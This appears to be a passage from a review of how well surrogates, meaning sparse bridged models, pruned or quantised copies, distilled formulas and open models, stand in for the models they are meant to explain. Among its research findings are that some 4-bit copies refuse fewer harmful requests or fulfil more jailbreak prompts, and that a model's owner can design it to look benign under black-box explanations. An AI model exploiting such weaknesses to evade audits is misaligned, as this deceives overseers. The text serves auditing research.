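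The researchers also used one of these circuits to predict failures on inputs they had not used to find it. The task was to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another. The circuit works out the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head then checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. The researchers reasoned that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average, and that a very long list should lower it. Both changes caused the expected errors in the complete sparse model, which closed simple lists with two brackets after the comment and long nested lists with only one. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

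This prediction is better evidence about unfamiliar inputs than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers knew how the model reached its answer and could work out where it would go wrong. But they were studying the sparse model itself, and each circuit took roughly a day of a researcher's work. The prediction also held for dense models because they shared the weakness, but nobody could have relied on that beforehand.

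To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with *bridges*, one before each attention step and one before each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, using a linear map and then keeping only the largest values, and a linear decoder that translates them back. Training penalises translation errors in both directions. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of mixtures of the two models, in which the activations cross a bridge partway through.

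The 16-fold figure compares sparse and dense models that the researchers trained separately, not these bridged models, so it doesn't show that a small circuit in a sparse model explains a dense one. The evidence for the bridges comes from two tasks on a four-layer dense model. In the first, the researchers moved a single channel in the sparse model from its value for double quotation marks towards its value for single ones, and carried the change over the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The same procedure had a weaker effect in the second task, which was to predict whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results show that the two models share some information that can be translated between them, but not that they compute the answers by the same steps.

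Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret a frontier model fully in this way, and they have not yet managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take less computing power, but it would bring back the problem of circuits taken from a single kind of prompt, because the sparse model would have learned to match the target only on the examples of deception that its builders had thought of.

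## Pruned and quantised models that are deployed

Researchers who extract circuits or train transcoders still have the full model to compare with. But when a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, users get the reduced model, while the evidence about its behaviour often comes from the full one. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes the usual case on phones and laptops, where a developer evaluates the original and someone else makes the smaller copy that people use, often with a single command. Whoever makes the copy usually checks that it is still capable, but not that it still refuses the same requests.

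### How pruning and quantisation work

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero or deletes whole parts of it. Suppose a neuron multiplies four inputs by 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.02 and adds up the results. Pruning the two weights closest to zero leaves only 0.8 and 0.3. If all four inputs are 1, the sum changes from 1.07 to 1.10. If the inputs are 0, 4, 0 and 1, it changes from −0.18 to 0. Small weights are therefore safe to remove only if their inputs stay small.

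Deleting scattered weights does little to speed up a model on ordinary hardware, so engineers often remove whole neurons or layers. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLPs, and pruning 30% of all its MLP neurons removes about 11,000. Removing 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduces it from 8.03 to 6.29 billion weights and makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, these values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. With eight bits there are 256 values, about 0.006 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.235. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original. Some methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, use sample texts to choose the rounded values, so the copy depends partly on which texts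 the engineer picked.

### The images that pruned networks get wrong

By 2019, engineers knew that image classifiers could lose most of their weights and remain almost as accurate. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined whether the small loss was spread evenly across classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, removing weights gradually during training. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%. The change in accuracy for 637 of the classes differed significantly from the average. The classes that did worse than average lost far more than the others gained.

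They also looked for images on which pruning changed the answer. For each image, they compared the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks with that of the 30 unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, the two predictions differed on 5,136 images, about 10% of the test set.

Compression probably does not account for all of this count. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.65%, yet the same method flagged 2,019 images and 58 classes. At the significance level that Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would be flagged by chance. The flagged images probably reflect differences between training runs, since each group of 30 networks was trained separately. The method flagged clearly more images only at heavier levels of pruning, with 3,073 at 70% and 5,136 at 90%.

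The flagged images were hard even for the unpruned networks, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 images, they judged that 43.55% of the flagged ones required distinguishing between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. They also found a wrong or inadequate label on 20.05% of the flagged images. Some of the changed answers were therefore on photographs with no clearly right answer.

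Hooker and colleagues also tested the pruned networks on changed inputs. On the ordinary test set, networks with 90% of their weights pruned lost about 5% of the original accuracy. On artificially degraded versions of the same photographs, they lost between 7.73% (altered brightness) and 40.11% (one kind of visual noise) relative to unpruned networks on the same images. Testing only on the ordinary photographs would have greatly understated the difference between the pruned and unpruned networks. The networks quantised to 8 bits had fewer affected classes (119 to 144), but the researchers did not report how the quantised networks performed on degraded images.

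### Changed answers behind a stable average

Language models show the same pattern, and here researchers compare a compressed copy directly with its own original. If $c_i$ is 1 when the original answers question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $c'_i$ is the same for the copy, then *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) defines the *flip rate* over $N$ questions as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{c_i \neq c'_i\}$$

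The flip rate is the share of answers that go from right to wrong when a model is pruned or quantised, plus the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two shares. If 60 of 1,000 answers become wrong and 55 become right, accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but 11.5% of the answers have flipped.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure for compressed language models. The researchers applied six quantisation schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and tested them on seven standard tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Only one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and kept everything else at 16, caused almost no flips. When the researchers dropped layers from the end of a model, flips rose almost linearly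 while accuracy hardly changed. These figures exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the count on multiple-choice tests by another 20% to 40%.

Gains and losses nearly cancel because a model prefers its right answers more strongly than its wrong ones, so compression changes a smaller share of the right ones. This offsets the fact that a changed right answer is always wrong, while a changed wrong answer may land on another wrong option. On a test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave its first choice a probability 0.758 higher than its second when it was right, but only 0.434 higher when it was wrong. After 4-bit quantisation, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed. At these rates, a model that originally got 600 of 1,000 questions right would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If half of those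 53 became right, accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, has the same weakness. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each word, so lower is better. If compression raises the log-probability of some words and lowers that of others by the same total amount, perplexity doesn't change.

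Dutta and colleagues accept that measuring accuracy may be enough if the copy will be used for almost exactly what the benchmark tests. For other uses, flips are a warning, because copies with many flips did significantly worse than their originals on a test of open-ended conversation. Flips were more common on harder tasks and less common in larger models, though 4-bit quantisation still flipped 3% to 8% of the larger models' answers.

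A flip rate requires questions with known answers, which an auditor may not have for deployment inputs. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, instead counted how often a copy's most likely next token differs from the original's. This rate closely followed the *total variation* between the two models' probabilities $p$ and $q$, which is half the sum of $|p - q|$ over all possible next tokens. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the median ratio of the two was 1.05. The relationship held for all eight models on computer code reserved for a later test, but the ratio fell below one on code for two of three further models. The auditor still has to run both models on the new kind of text.

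### A circuit switched off and a circuit reversed

Flips don't show what changed inside a copy. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) used the hand-built circuit for the name task to examine the insides of pruned copies of GPT-2 small. They made twelve copies by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen by weight size or at random, and did not retrain any of them.

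They tested each copy on 300 sentences and measured how much each head contributed to the copy's preference for the right name. They also swapped activations between prompts to see which heads and connections still mattered, and measured perplexity on 1,000 children's stories. The table gives the results at 30% pruning, including the average logit margin for the right name.

| Parts removed | Margin | Right name preferred | Perplexity |
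|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.942 | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| Heads, by size | 0.200 | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| Heads, at random | −0.706 | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| Neurons, by size | −2.475 | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| Neurons, at random | −0.896 | 35.6% | 102.1 |

Removing the heads with the smallest weights disabled the circuit, because these tended to be its output heads. Pruning 30% of heads removed 10 of the circuit's 26. At 50% and 70%, the heads that write a name to the output contributed nothing, and the pruned models were right 45.7% and 47.9% of the time, close to chance.

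Removing 30% of the neurons by size made the heads that copy the right name favour the wrong one, although all 26 heads in the circuit kept their weights. The copying heads' contribution to the margin fell from +3.576 to −1.102. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the right one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that the heads still copied names, but read from a residual stream that removing the neurons had corrupted. With 70% of the neurons gone, the margin was only −0.692, presumably because too little information was left to direct the heads to either name.

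The paper's explanation of why these neurons matter is less secure, because the paper contradicts itself about which ones were removed. In the method section, the rule is to delete the neurons with the smallest weights, but the explanation of the reversal depends on deleting those with the largest. The random copies also had negative margins, so the reversal doesn't depend entirely on the rule. Random head removal had this effect too, because it deleted earlier heads that the name-copying heads rely on.

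Judged by perplexity, the reversed copy looked less damaged than both random copies at 30%, but its margin was far worse. The same happened at 50%, where removing neurons by size gave a perplexity of 262 and a margin of −1.318, compared with 300 and −0.502 for random neurons. Checking whether the circuit's heads were still there would also have missed the problem, but measuring accuracy on the name task would have caught it, since 17.7% on a choice between two names is much worse than guessing.

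The researchers repeated the test on a task in which the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. GPT-2 small does this mainly with its MLPs. Removing neurons by size reversed the model's preference for later years at every pruning level and left at most 0.2% of answers right, compared with 94.0% before pruning. Removing heads by size did less damage, leaving 66.1% of answers right at 30% pruning and 53.5% at 50%. Which parts are harmful to remove therefore depends on the task.

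These are extreme cases. Even the perplexity of 74.6 is more than six times the original's. Nobody would deploy such a copy without retraining it, and retraining might repair or change the circuit. The researchers used only one small model and did not test whether the reversal occurs with other wordings.

### Correcting the shift after removing layers

Removing a layer causes a distribution shift inside the model, much like the one in the full replacement models. Layer $\ell$ normally adds $f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ to the residual stream $h_{\ell-1}$. Without layer $\ell$, the next layer receives only $h_{\ell-1}$, which is unlike its inputs during training.

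Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs*, put a cheap linear estimate in place of the missing term:

$$\hat h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + h_{\ell-1}A + b$$

To find the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$, they run the original model on 256 samples of web text and record what goes into the layer and what it adds. They then choose the $A$ and $b$ that minimise the squared error on these records, with a small penalty on large values. This is ridge regression, which has an exact solution, so no training is needed. A compressed form of the correction needs less than 0.25% of the computation of the layer it replaces.

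With a quarter of the layers removed, the correction recovered accuracy in 22 of 24 combinations of model and layer-selection rule. The largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 71.0% on seven benchmarks before pruning. When the researchers removed late layers but kept the last one, its accuracy fell to 43.3%, and the correction raised it to 59.1%. With a better choice of layers, accuracy fell only to 61.2%, and the correction added one point. The correction also helped on Wikipedia text, a different source from the samples used to fit it, where it reduced the first pruned version's perplexity from 1,179 to 51.

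The linear correction did not always help. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on an earlier Llama, it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points under one rule and 0.5 under another. Fitting it to encyclopaedia text or instructions instead of web text did not remove the 0.5-point loss. When Bahri and colleagues removed random layers from a smaller model, the correction lowered accuracy from 38.2% to 36.1%. They suspect that a linear correction can't imitate what some layers do, especially because it treats each position separately and cannot move information between words.

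A linear fit can also match the samples perfectly and be wrong elsewhere. Suppose a layer adds half of its input when the input is positive and nothing when it is negative. If all the samples lie between 1 and 3, the fitted rule adds half the input and has no error on them. On an input of −2, the rule adds −1 where the layer would add 0, so the copy would do better without the correction. Bahri and colleagues measured accuracy and perplexity, not whether the corrected copy gives the same answers as the original. Even their best-corrected Llama copy was about nine points below the full model, so its answers must often differ.

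### Refusals before and after quantisation

Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning contain few requests that a model should refuse, so they barely test whether a compressed copy still refuses them. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, measured how often this matters in 51 combinations of six models and their precision levels. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters. For each combination, the study scored the quality of ordinary answers and counted refusals of openly harmful requests.

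In nine of the compressed copies, quality stayed within two points of the original's or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in Llama-3.2-1B quantised with GPTQ, whose refusals dropped by 68.2 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. Seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ showed this pattern. Copies in three formats from llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers, had refusal rates within 3 points of the originals'. These formats use roughly five, six and eight bits per weight. Language models rather than people judged the answers, but a second judge from another company agreed on 89.9% of the 11,470 answers it checked, and its verdicts changed none of the nine cases.

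Kaya tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on several sets of prompts and fixed most of the comparisons in advance. One set was a stress test of how easily refusals give way, and another contained 400 jailbreak prompts that were not used to plan the study. The table shows how each 4-bit copy differed from its 16-bit original, in percentage points.

| Model | Harmful replies in the stress test | Jailbreak prompts fulfilled | Harmless prompts in jailbreak style refused | Plainly safe requests refused |
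|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 | +1.2 |

Only the increase for Qwen2.5-3B in the stress test and the fall for Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts were statistically significant in the main tests. Either test alone would therefore have missed the effect of quantisation on one of these models.

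The Llama copy fulfilled 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was probably reacting to the style and not recognising harm any better, though this second comparison was exploratory. The size of the increase for Qwen2.5-3B is also uncertain. It was 6.2 points based on an automatic judge and 19.4 points, with a range of 6.0 to 33.4, based on Kaya's own labels.

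Changed answers alone did not indicate a change in safety. The judged outcome differed between the 8-bit copies and the originals on 3.0% to 10.1% of stress-test prompts, but the differences went in both directions and the overall rates hardly changed. The share of changed outcomes therefore needs a baseline. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on compressing a decision model, describes a way to count only the changes beyond those caused by restarting the same model or changing the batch of inputs.

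To find out why the two models changed in opposite directions, Kaya altered the originals at random, by the same amount as 4-bit rounding does. On average, these copies behaved much like the originals. When Kaya reversed the sign of the real rounding error, the estimated effect reversed, and doubling the error made the effect larger. The changes therefore came from the particular rounding errors of that quantisation method, and another method with the same number of bits would make different errors. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama-3.2-3B, and a common llama.cpp format of about five bits changed neither.

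Differences between quantised copies of the same model may help to explain why studies disagree. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused about 21 points less often after GPTQ quantisation, while Kaya's GPTQ copy of the same model fulfilled jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. The studies used different copies and different prompts, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered more.

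Other work on quantisation is similarly mixed. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models for stereotypes, including on questions where the text doesn't contain the answer and the right reply is "unknown". At 3 bits, the models showed bias on 6% to 21% of the items where they had shown none at full precision, and they chose "unknown" 17.4% less often. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. According to *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), the same study found that pruning often did more damage than quantisation. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds inconclusive results for quantisation after training, while methods that include quantisation in training tend to weaken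 safety.

### Can a cheaper check find the changed copies?

Kaya found that the likelihood a copy gives to ordinary text does not reliably identify the copies whose refusals have changed, so developers cannot use it to avoid repeating every safety test on every copy. A version of Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error lost almost no likelihood, yet the rate at which it fulfilled jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 points lower. The Qwen2.5-3B copy that lost the most likelihood showed no change in the stress test.

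Measurements inside the model were not much better. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. Kadadekar found this direction almost unchanged in every copy tested, including those that had stopped refusing. Kaya measured how far each copy's activations had moved along it. The shift caused by the real rounding errors matched the direction of the change in behaviour, but activations in several copies that behaved normally had moved nearly as far.

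Kadadekar had more success with an index based on how varied and how long a copy's refusals are. The index flagged all ten of the most worrying copies and rated 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low risk. But Kadadekar chose its weights and cut-off using those same copies, and says that it would need recalibrating for other software. It also requires running each copy on harmful requests to collect refusals, so it can help decide which copies need closer testing but can't replace that testing.

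## Surrogates built or chosen from outside the system

Companies that sell access to a model rarely let outsiders see its weights, so outsiders cannot prune it, extract a circuit or train a transcoder. An outside auditor can usually query the model, but sometimes has only a table of decisions the system has already made. The auditor can fit a simple model to the target's answers, or examine an open-weight model and assume that the closed one behaves the same way.

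### Fitting a simple model to the target's answers

*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, uses the term *model distillation* for training a readable model to reproduce the target's outputs from the same inputs. (Engineers also use the term for training one network to imitate a group of networks.) The readable model is usually linear, a decision tree or additive. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and gives one answer at the end of each branch. An additive model has the form

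$$g(x) = c + s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_n(x_n) + \sum_{j<k} s_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the features. Each $s_j$ is a curve that a reader can plot, such as the points that a risk score adds at each age. Each $s_{jk}$ covers two features that act together.

The auditor can fit such a model to the target's answers on many inputs (a global surrogate) or only to its answers around one input (a local surrogate). Two common local methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, explain the answer to one text by making many copies of it with some of the words removed, querying the target on each copy, and fitting a linear model with one weight per word. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, calculate that explaining 50 examples with 1,000 queries each would cost more than $100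 on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A target's owner can also design it to look benign under such explanations, and Liu and colleagues warn more generally that people could misuse these methods to produce misleading interpretations.

When the target gives a category, fidelity can be the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same one. When it gives a number, the usual measure is

$$R^2(f,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

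where $f$ is the target and $g$ the surrogate. A score of 1 means that they always agree. A score of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always giving the target's average output, and a negative score means that it does worse than that.

Suppose an insurer's model sets the yearly premium at the square of the customer's age, so that a 30-year-old pays $900. An auditor who doesn't know this rule collects premiums for customers spread evenly between 20 and 40. The best straight line through them is 60 times the age minus 867. In that range it is off by at most $67, and its fidelity is 0.99. But for a 70-year-old, the line predicts $3,333 and the insurer charges $4,900. Over the ages from 60 to 80, the fidelity is about −3.2. A decision tree fitted to the same customers would be even further off, because it would give everyone over 40 the premium it assigns to its oldest group, which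 is at most $1,600.

With query access, the auditor could have asked about older customers and found the problem at once. Such problems are harder to find when there are many features, because nobody can try every combination. An auditor who has only past decisions cannot query the system at all. The formulas that GPT-6 Astra fitted to the stroke models stayed close to the models' outputs on later patients, but those patients came from the same trial.

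### Comparing a copy with a model of real outcomes

Researchers extracted decision trees from neural networks as early as the 1990s. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to risk scores used by police, courts and lenders. They assumed that the auditor cannot query the target and has only a table of people's features, scores and later outcomes.

The researchers fitted two additive models to the same table, a *mimic model* to reproduce the scores and an *outcome model* to predict the real outcomes. Because both models are sums of curves, the researchers could subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. If the mimic model's curve for age is higher than the outcome model's at 25, the score probably assigns 25-year-olds more risk than their outcomes justify.

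They first tried the method on scores whose workings were partly known. One was a published formula for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The researchers used it to score 126,457 stops described by 40 features, and the mimic model recovered these weights and gave the other features 0. This was an easy test, since the formula is itself additive. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used only eight, and the mimic model gave weight to only those eight.

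They then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, using data that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from one US county. The mimic and outcome models showed very similar effects for earlier offences but differed on race. COMPAS gave African Americans a higher risk and white people a lower one than the outcomes suggested, though Tan and colleagues point out that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination. The models also differed on people aged 18 and 19, whom COMPAS rated as low risk although the outcome model put the highest risk among the young.

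The disagreements about age are in the age groups with the least data. Only 3% of the people were between 18 and 20, and 0.5% were over 70. The researchers could not tell whether COMPAS really treats these groups differently or whether the groups were too small to learn from. A county with many more elderly defendants would therefore need a new audit.

The researchers also had to consider that the audit data might differ from the data used to build a score. The Chicago score was almost unrelated to outcomes for scores below 350, then rose steeply with them. The score may have matched outcomes well on its original data before the population changed, or the police may have rescaled it. The researchers straightened the relationship before fitting the mimic model. This makes the two models comparable, but if the population had changed, it also removes the evidence of that change.

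A mimic model can also be inaccurate because the target uses information that the auditor doesn't have. If that information helps to predict the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should make large errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues based a statistical test on this, which indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked at least one important feature that COMPAS used.

### Linear surrogates and a held-out income range

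Tan and colleagues did not test a mimic model on a population left out of the fitting. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) ran a small test of this kind. He trained neural networks to predict numbers, fitted a linear surrogate to each network's outputs, and fitted a second linear model to the real data for comparison.

On medical insurance cost data, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in real costs, the ordinary linear model for 78%, and the surrogate for only 67%. Eshbaugh concludes that the network outperformed the linear model because of the behaviour that a straight line cannot copy. The surrogate probably also copied some of the network's mistakes, because the best line through the network's outputs differs from the best line through the real costs only if the network's errors rise or fall with the inputs.

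Eshbaugh tested the effect of distribution shift using California house prices. He trained the network and the surrogate only on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, and tested both on unseen homes from that range and on the bottom and top 10%. The table shows each model's root mean squared error in predicting the real price.

| Homes | Fidelity to the network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
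|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Top 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

At the bottom of the price range, the network predicted prices almost as well as before, but the surrogate no longer matched it. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network being strongly nonlinear there. $R^2$ may also exaggerate the mismatch, because it divides the surrogate's error by the variation in the network's outputs, which could be smaller among cheaper homes.

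Expensive homes were outside the range used to fit both the network and the surrogate. On these homes, the surrogate matched the network as well as it did on familiar ones, but the network's error rose by nearly 80%. The surrogate's error rose less, so an auditor who used it to estimate the network's error on expensive homes would get too low a figure. Fidelity cannot be used to detect this problem, because it measures only whether the surrogate follows the network. The experiment is limited because a fidelity of 0.65 on familiar homes is already poor, and a more flexible surrogate might have behaved differently.

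### An open model in place of a closed one

Simple formulas suit targets that take a table of features. A chatbot takes any text, so auditors and researchers often study an open language model and hope that their findings also apply to a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how far this is justified across all 55 pairs of eleven models. Eight came from the Llama and Qwen families, and the three closed ones were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

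Their main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage of text. The model must reply "true" or "false". From the probabilities it gives to the two replies, the researchers computed the *log-odds*:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x)$$

A model that gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.1 has log-odds of 2.2, and a model that gives them equal probabilities has log-odds of 0. An outsider can compute the log-odds for any closed model whose provider reports the probabilities of its most likely next tokens.

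*Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds over all the questions. To find out why a model gives its answer, the researchers removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. If removing a sentence lowers the log-odds from 2.2 to 0, that sentence has an *attribution* of 2.2. *Attribution fidelity* is the squared correlation between two models' attributions, over 27,516 removed sentences. Both measures ignore scale, so they can equal 1 even if one model's log-odds are always three times the other's.

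Across the 55 pairs, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the relevant case for an outside auditor, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168.

Random noise doesn't explain why the attributions agree so poorly. The researchers ran every model five more times and found that even the noisiest pair could have scored 0.913. Some of the agreement they found, however, has little to do with what the sentences mean. Removing the question moves almost any model away from its answer, and effects like this would produce a score of about 0.175 on their own. They would produce only 0.017 when just the sentences from the passage are counted, and the median score on those sentences was 0.404.

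Much of the prediction fidelity arises because competent models give positive log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and negative ones when it is "false". Their scores therefore form two clusters, and any two such models will correlate well. Attributions are differences between log-odds, so this effect cancels out. The gap between the two medians therefore does not show that models agree on the answers but not on the reasons for them. Chlenski and colleagues checked for this effect by holding the correct answer constant.

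| Questions included | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Among questions with the same correct answer, the two measures are much closer, and where both models are also right, attribution fidelity is clearly higher. High prediction fidelity therefore shows mainly that two models get the same questions right. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs with higher prediction fidelity also tended to have higher attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94).

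### Similar attention, different reasons

The researchers measured how much each of the five open models they ran themselves attended to each sentence just before answering. Any two of these models agreed closely, with a median squared correlation of 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers matched the others' poorly, attended to the same sentences. But an open model's attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

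One reason is that attention is never negative, whereas a sentence can push a model towards either answer. The researchers also compared attention with the size of each attribution, ignoring its direction. Among sentences from the passage, attention accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in attribution size. Two models can attend to the same sentence and use it differently, so an auditor who sees an open model attend to a suspicious sentence learns very little about whether that sentence affects the closed model's answer.

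Another internal measurement did better. Removing a sentence changes the vector from which the model computes its reply. Among passage sentences, the size of this change in one model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. The direction of the change was much less consistent across models.

### What the comparison leaves out

Chlenski and colleagues could not test the GPT-5 family or Anthropic's Claude models, because the providers do not give users token probabilities. An auditor could estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times, but at 100 repeats the BoolQ test would take about three million queries per model. Repetition would also not help where a model gives nearly all the probability to one answer, since every reply would be the same. Attribution fidelity for those models is therefore unknown.

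Even for the closed models that the researchers tested, the services report only the 19 most likely tokens, so the figure for "false" can be missing when a model is nearly sure of "true". The researchers excluded these cases, which removed about a quarter of the sentences for pairs that include GPT-4.1.

A closed target can also change during an audit. In the five repeated runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical outputs each time, but its attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier. The researchers put the difference down to a change in the model Google was serving.

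The BoolQ questions are not a distribution shift for either model, but a result from WinoGrande shows what happens when the inputs change. In this test, the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two options. Llama 3.1 8B had a median prediction fidelity of 0.710 to three larger Llama models on BoolQ, but only 0.039 on WinoGrande. An auditor who chose it as a surrogate based on BoolQ would have had almost no useful information about the larger models on WinoGrande.

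In the second, the researchers took 400 examples in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another, and replaced the original instructions with ten alternatives written by an optimisation program. The models' answers became more alike, with the average squared correlation rising from 0.385 to 0.480. However, when new instructions changed one model's answer to an example, they rarely changed another model's in a similar way. The average squared correlation between the changes was 0.092. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 it was 0.095, although that pair had a prediction fidelity of 0.840. Companies that deploy chatbots usually write their own instructions, and these figures suggest that an auditor cannot rely on one model to find out how another will react to those instructions.

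### Knowing when to trust an open model

The surrogate is quite good on some questions and nearly useless on others, and an average over all questions combines both kinds. Chlenski and colleagues found a way to separate them without the closed model. For each question, they measured how much the open model's answer depended on the most important sentence in the passage, and called this *support*.

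One study used Qwen 2.5 14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and compared which passage sentence each model relied on most. In the third of questions with the highest support, the two models relied most on the same sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% from choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question. In the other two-thirds, they agreed 47% of the time. The results were similar for five other targets and for a second open model.

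The surrogate's confidence was not a good substitute for support. In all 12 combinations of surrogate and target, the two models agreed no more often on the most important sentence when the surrogate was more confident. A model can be certain of an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence. In BoolQ, this often happens when the answer is "false" because the passage doesn't mention something. Support was a much weaker guide to agreement for these answers. Support is also untested outside BoolQ, so an auditor would have to check it again on another kind of text.

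### Evidence in favour of surrogates

Other studies report that models that are small or need little compute are good stand-ins for large ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) examined whether a small language model can predict how changing the training data will affect a larger one. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets, such as Wikipedia text or text chosen by a selection method, and measured every model's loss (its prediction error) on six test sets. They then calculated how closely a small model's losses followed those of a 760-million-parameter model across the training datasets.

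Agreement between the small and larger models was generally high, even for a model of 57 million parameters trained with 175 times less computing power. It held on two tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less computing power, still agreed well with the larger model on four of the test sets but were less reliable on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The study varied the training data but kept the same six test sets. It therefore shows that a small model can help a developer choose training data for a known task, but not how the larger model will handle new kinds of input.

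Liu and colleagues used cheap models to produce LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations of expensive ones. They first screen the cheap model on up to 50 inputs sampled from the task. It passes if, at 99% confidence, its explanations are at least 90% as faithful as the expensive model's own. They then use its explanation for an input only when both models give the same answer, and otherwise generate one with the expensive model.

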